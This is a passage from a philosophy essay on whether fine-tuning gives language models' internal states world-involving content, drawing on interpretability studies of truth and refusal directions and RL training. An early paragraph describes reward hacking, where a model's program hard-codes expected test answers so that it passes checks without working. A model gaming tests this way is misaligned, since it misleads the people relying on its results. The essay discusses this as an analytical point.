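Developers also train models with rewards from automatic checks. For example, a model might be asked to write a program that returns the larger of two numbers, and receive a reward if the program gives the right result for all ten test pairs. In mathematics, a proof checker can test whether each step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones. No person rates the answer, so a confident tone or an agreeable manner can't bring a reward.

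This seems to answer Cojocariu's complaint about borrowed standards, but it often leaves less of the world for a model to track. A program's text and the rules of its programming language determine its results, at least in simple cases, just as the moves in Othello determine the board. Whether a formal proof is valid likewise depends on its symbols and the rules. A state that tracks these things does more than track which words usually follow which, but a text-only theorist could still say that its function concerns a formal language, since the rewards don't favor states that track rain or Warsaw.

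The checks also have a problem similar to that of pleasing raters. A program that contained only a list of the ten expected answers would pass all the tests but fail on an eleventh pair. If training often rewarded programs like this, it would select states for passing tests rather than for producing correct programs. People also write the tests, so the tests can include their mistaken beliefs about the right result. Similarly, a program that compares a model's answer about Poland with a stored answer is automatic, but it depends on whoever wrote the stored answer.

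Some automatic rewards depend on the world more directly. Suppose a model forecasts whether it will rain in Warsaw tomorrow, and its reward depends on a rain gauge there. If it rains when every forecaster and rater expected sun, a model that predicted rain still gets the reward, so the reward can be right even when everyone's belief about the weather is wrong. The world still affects the reward through an instrument, and swapping "rain" and "sun" in the gauge's output would reverse the update, just as swapping a judge's labels would.

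Robots are another case. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe recent models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from combinations of images, language, bodily states and sequences of actions. They think that training selects at least some of these models' internal states because they help choose actions that produce a particular result in the world. If a robot's task is to put a cup on a shelf, a state that misrepresents where the shelf is can lead to a broken cup, even if a description of the scene would sound plausible.

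## What does fine-tuning add to states that pretraining has already formed?

Fine-tuning with rewards from judges, tests and instruments acts on a network that pretraining has already formed. By then the model can name capitals, so it already has the internal states that help it do this. Some people therefore think that fine-tuning adds nothing essential to what those states represent. An optimist about pretraining can say that the state for Warsaw already has the function of tracking Warsaw, and that later training can at most make it more accurate. Another argument for this view is that fine-tuning is too slight to turn states that aren't about anything into states that are.

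### Is fine-tuning too slight to matter?

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, makes the second argument. Language models' impressive performance is why people ask whether they mean anything, and pretraining is responsible for most of that performance. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3 could work as a chatbot, and it beat older fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks. Grindrod thinks it would be odd if fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure" that developers had used for years, turned out to supply what models need in order to mean anything. Grindrod concludes that teleosemantic theories of mental states imply that language models lack such states, not that pretraining supplies what they need.

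Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, similarly observe that "even models without RLHF produce apparently meaningful text". They explain this by a causal link between a model's training data and its output, so a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish. A photocopy of a sentence about Shakespeare is likewise about Shakespeare because a causal chain leads back to the person who wrote the sentence.

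A photocopy of Shakespeare is meaningful, although nothing inside the photocopier has the function of tracking Shakespeare. So text can be meaningful even if the states that produced it have no world-involving functions. The remark about models without RLHF therefore doesn't show that base models have such functions. It is a better objection to the claim that a model's sentences mean nothing until fine-tuning.

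Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to Grindrod that how well a system performs and whether its states have content are "orthogonal issues". Many simple organisms have states with content, and a complex system might do impressive things without having any such states. So fine-tuning could introduce a new standard of correctness even if it contributes little to a model's performance.

The reply seems right, and dogs bred for hunting support it. Hunters have been breeding pointers for a few centuries, a short time compared with how long evolution took to produce a dog's eyes and nose. The breeding added little to the dog's abilities, but it gave pointing its function. But the breeders didn't give the dog's nose the function of detecting animals, which it already had. This suggests that a short period of selection can give functions only to the things it selects. So a version of Grindrod's worry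 remains, because fine-tuning may be too slight to have selected the states in question. Whether it is depends on what fine-tuning does inside a model.

### What fine-tuning changes inside models

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with versions tuned on example answers and with the finished "instruct" versions. To find where a model stores facts, they gave it a false statement such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the matching true statement about Paris. If a replacement made the model classify the statement as true, that part of the network held relevant information.

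The resulting maps were almost the same before and after fine-tuning, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher throughout the Llama family. The maps are coarse, however, because the researchers set the lower half of the values to zero and rounded the rest to tenths. When the researchers moved activations between models, those from the base model almost always worked in the fine-tuned one, but the reverse often failed. So the fine-tuned models could still use the old representations of facts but had also developed new ones.

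Du and colleagues then studied two directions in the activations, one that separates true statements from false ones and one that makes a model refuse requests. They found each direction separately in the base model and in the finished Llama model, and tested both versions on the finished model.

| Test on the finished model | Using its own direction | Using the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
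| Truth probe's accuracy on statements about cities | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Harmful requests refused after removing the refusal direction | 1% | 95% |
| Harmless requests refused after adding the refusal direction | 100% | 8% |

Without intervention, the fine-tuned model refused 98% of the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. Fine-tuning had kept the truth direction and largely replaced the refusal direction. This makes sense because ordinary text contains many statements about cities but few polite refusals to explain how to make explosives.

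Fine-tuning may still have made the truth direction more useful. On statements about cities, the base model's probe was 81.1% accurate on the base model's activations and 95.9% accurate on the finished model's, so fine-tuning had left true and false statements better separated along that direction. On the other five sets of statements, accuracy changed by less than four percentage points.

Fine-tuning can also improve a mechanism that it was not designed to improve. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave models descriptions of what seven boxes contained, with statements such as "The apple is in Box F", and then asked what was in one of the boxes. In the base model Llama-7B, they identified 72 attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another, that together did as well as the whole model. They then tested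 the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with the original weights frozen | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, with all weights free to change | 82% | 72% |

Guessing would score 14%, and randomly chosen sets of heads scored almost nothing. The two models trained on arithmetic also used more heads. When the researchers searched those models from scratch, they found sets of 175 heads that roughly included the original 72.

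Fine-tuning on arithmetic problems improved the tracking of boxes, even though those problems don't mention apples in boxes, presumably because something in the mechanism was useful for arithmetic. So the fact that a state became more accurate doesn't show that fine-tuning selected it for what it tracks.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring them out?

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is a hard test of this idea because it makes models much better at mathematics.

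Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models solved more when given enough attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its reinforcement-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

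A base model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will nearly always fail on its first try, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 tries (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶). Fine-tuning can make such rare successes common. They don't seem to be just lucky guesses, since one base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved on a test of school mathematics.

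How often a model solves problems can depend on a few words. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a small base model write solutions to 120 competition problems. They used its trained counterpart's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. On a single attempt, the base model alone solved 10.0% of the problems, the counterpart solved 19.3%, and the mixture solved 18.4%. Just making the base model start with "Alright", as its counterpart always did, raised its score to 13.2%.

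The word *Alright* seems to work as a learned cue. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that fixing the first two tokens of an answer can bring a base model close to its trained counterpart. It also reports that an arbitrary token can have this effect if it replaces the usual cue in the training data.

Other researchers think reinforcement learning also creates abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning joins steps a base model can already perform into chains of reasoning that the base model lacked. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that were inactive early in training and active by the end, along with many older ones that the training only strengthened.

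*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports evidence on both sides of whether reinforcement learning gives a pretrained model new abilities. In one experiment, reinforcement learning had apparently taught a model to solve 29 problems, but the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. In another, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest improvement in reasoning. These experiments used fairly small models, so they may not show what much longer training does to much larger ones. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, treats the question as open.

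Whichever side is right about abilities, bringing out an existing one can be a kind of selection. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small model two methods for arithmetic puzzles in which symbols stood for the numbers 0 to 10. One performs the operations in order, which suits puzzles that ask for the result, and the other undoes them from the end, which suits puzzles that ask for the starting number. At first the model chose between the methods at random and solved about 80% of the easier puzzles. Reinforcement learning on harder ones taught it to match the method to the puzzle, and its accuracy rose to at least 95%. Models that had learned only one method stayed at about 50% or 60%, and no model invented a new method.

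The rewards explain why the model now works backwards on some puzzles and forwards on others. On the selected-effects theory, whatever matches methods to puzzles therefore has the function of picking the method that works, even though it picks between existing methods. This function concerns arithmetic, since nothing outside the puzzle affected the reward. It is harder to say whether the methods themselves gained a function, because the model had both before it received any rewards.

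### Old traits with new functions

Biologists have a similar problem with feathers, which may have first spread because they kept animals warm and only later become useful for flight. *Exaptation* (Gould and Vrba, 1982) points out that biologists often confuse what a feature was originally selected for with what it is good for now. In principle, a feather could gain the function of helping with flight without changing at all, if feathered animals began to survive because they could fly.

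The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith allows for this in his modern-history theory, which ties a trait's function to why selection has recently maintained it. Under the definition quoted in *Proper Function and Recent Selection* (Schwartz, 1999), a trait has the function of doing something if traits of its kind exist now partly because earlier ones were selected for doing it in the recent past. Flight is then a function of feathers, whatever purpose they first served.

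Suppose, as the sceptics think, that pretraining kept the state for Warsaw only because it helped to predict words. If fine-tuning then maintained the state because it made answers about Poland true, the state would have gained the function of tracking Warsaw, even if none of the weights behind it had changed. So the finding that fine-tuning leaves a model's truth direction almost unchanged doesn't settle whether fine-tuning gave that direction a function, since the direction would also be unchanged if nothing had disturbed it.

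The theory also needs a definition of "recent". Paul Griffiths, who defends a similar theory, suggests a period long enough for a useless trait to degenerate noticeably, as the eyes of cave-dwelling animals do. Fine-tuning is very short by this measure. The reinforcement learning on the arithmetic puzzles lasted at most 1,000 steps, at a learning rate of 0.00001. With a weight decay of 0.1, an idle weight would lose only 0.1% of its value in that time (1,000 × 0.00001 × 0.1). A useless state could easily survive that, so the recent past of a fine-tuned model must include at least the later part of pretraining. This helps the optimists, because if pretraining gave a state the function of tracking Warsaw, the state still has that function when fine-tuning ends, even if no judge saw an answer about Poland.

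### Why a state survives fine-tuning

Schwartz's main objection to the modern-history theory is that a useful trait may have lasted for reasons unrelated to its use. There may have been no variation for selection to act on, or selection may have kept the trait for a different effect. For example, biologists bred mice without a gene called Syk to study its role in the immune system. Most of the mice died before or soon after birth, apparently because the gene also helps form blood vessels. Selection may therefore maintain the gene for its effect on blood vessels rather than its role in the immune system.

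The same doubt applies to a state that survives fine-tuning. Rewards may have preserved it because of what it tracks, but many methods also penalise a model for departing from its original behaviour, and that penalty can preserve a state that earns no reward. Suppose a state for Warsaw raises the probability of answering "Warsaw" instead of "Kraków" from 0.5 to 0.9, and judges give 1 for the true answer and 0 for the false one. Removing the state would lower the average reward by 0.4. It would also make the model's answers differ from the original model's, and the average penalty for that is

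β × [0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5 / 0.1)]

which is about 0.05 when β is 0.1. Another state might have the same effect on the choice between "colour" and "color", which the judges ignore, and a third might matter only for subjects that never come up in fine-tuning. (The figures are again invented.)

| What the state affects | Reward lost by removing it | Penalty for removing it |
|---|---|---|
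| "Warsaw" or "Kraków" | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| "colour" or "color" | 0 | 0.05 |
| Subjects that never come up | 0 | 0 |

The state for Warsaw survives mainly because it helps the model give true answers, which is a good reason to think it has a world-involving function. Only the penalty protects the spelling state, and the penalty would be the same even if the original model had been wrong about everything. A state that survives only because of the penalty can therefore keep whatever function pretraining gave it, but it can't gain a new function of tracking the world.

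Coelho Mollo and Millière mention this constraint in a footnote, as a way to balance preferences against fluency, but it matters more than that to their argument. A chatbot's state might carry information about Poland, contribute to true answers and have been through fine-tuning, yet remain because the penalty preserved it or because nothing would have changed it anyway. To show that fine-tuning gave the state its function, one has to show that the rewards made a difference to it.

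Some developers freeze all of a model's original weights and train only a small set of added ones, as with Goat-7B. Fine-tuning couldn't have changed Goat's original weights, so none of them can have survived because of it. All of FLoat-7B's weights could change during fine-tuning, and it tracks boxes just as well as Goat. It would be strange if fine-tuning could give functions to FLoat's states but not to Goat's.

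On Millikan's theory, a state's content depends on what uses it, so fine-tuning can give a state new content without changing the state itself. Suppose developers freeze a base model's weights and train added weights for accuracy, and some of these pass on the base model's state for Warsaw whenever a user asks for Poland's capital. If training kept those added weights because the answers were true, their function is to help produce true answers, and they have succeeded when the state matched the real capital. The Warsaw state then gains a new condition for being correct, because the added weights now use it.

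Schwartz proposes a different amendment, under which a trait has a function if selection favoured it for some effect at any time in the past and that effect has recently been useful. This also favours the optimists. If pretraining selected the state for tracking Warsaw, the state keeps that function as long as tracking Warsaw helps the chatbot, and there is no need to show that fine-tuning selected it again. If pretraining selected the state only for predicting words, recent usefulness isn't enough to give it the function of tracking Warsaw, and it must also have been selected for that later.

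To find out why a particular state survives fine-tuning, researchers could repeat the run and separate the part of each update due to the rewards from the part due to the penalty, as Rofin and colleagues separated the influences on Othello-GPT's board state. A cruder test would be to fine-tune a second copy of the base model with the judges' choices randomly shuffled. If the second copy's states for capitals stayed just as accurate, the rewards for accuracy probably weren't needed to preserve them in the first copy.

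### Lucky Pre-Training

Coelho Mollo and Millière also describe a case they call Lucky Pre-Training, in which two models have exactly the same weights. One was pretrained and then fine-tuned in the usual way. The other was only pretrained and arrived at the same weights by coincidence. Unlike the Swamp LLM, the lucky model has learned from text, so Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that it may have whatever functions pretraining can supply. But if a state in the ordinary model got its function from preference tuning, the matching state in the lucky model lacks that function.

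In the earlier Australia example, suppose 80% of the writers in both models' pretraining text gave the capital as Canberra, and both models now give "Canberra" a probability of 0.95. This is a success for the ordinary model, because judges rewarded the true answer, but a slight error for the lucky model, because pretraining favours 0.80.

It also matters how the coincidence happened, which Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open. The lucky model might have been trained on a different corpus, in which 95% of writers put "Canberra" and the rest of the text happened to produce the same weights. Prediction would then explain each weight in the ordinary way, and the only coincidence would be that two different histories had the same result. Alternatively, pretraining might have produced different weights, which a hardware fault then changed to match the ordinary model's. Those changes would be as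 accidental as the weights of the Swamp LLM, and a state that existed only because of them would have no function until further training preserved it.

The two models have the same weights, so they give the same probabilities for every prompt, and the same intervention on their states has the same effect in both. There is therefore no difference in behavior for a difference in function to explain. Function isn't needed to explain their successes either. If both models correctly name Poland's capital because they have a state that matches Poland, the match explains the lucky model's success as well as the ordinary model's, whether or not the state has the function of matching anything.

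The difference in history does explain why the states are there. It usually helps predict performance too, because a model's history is normally evidence about its mechanism. For example, someone who knows that judges rewarded true answers about many capitals has a reason to trust the model about capitals that nobody checked. But if we knew that the two models were identical, we could test one and apply the results to the other, regardless of their histories.

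If only fine-tuning supplies world-involving functions, the models would still differ in what counts as a mistake. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and both models kept answering "Warsaw", a state in the ordinary model would now misrepresent Poland, while the same state in the lucky model would still be doing what it is supposed to do. A researcher who wants to know how the models produce their answers can ignore this distinction, but a philosopher who wants to say which states are in error, without relying on what users want from the model, needs it and has to accept that examining the two networks would never reveal it.
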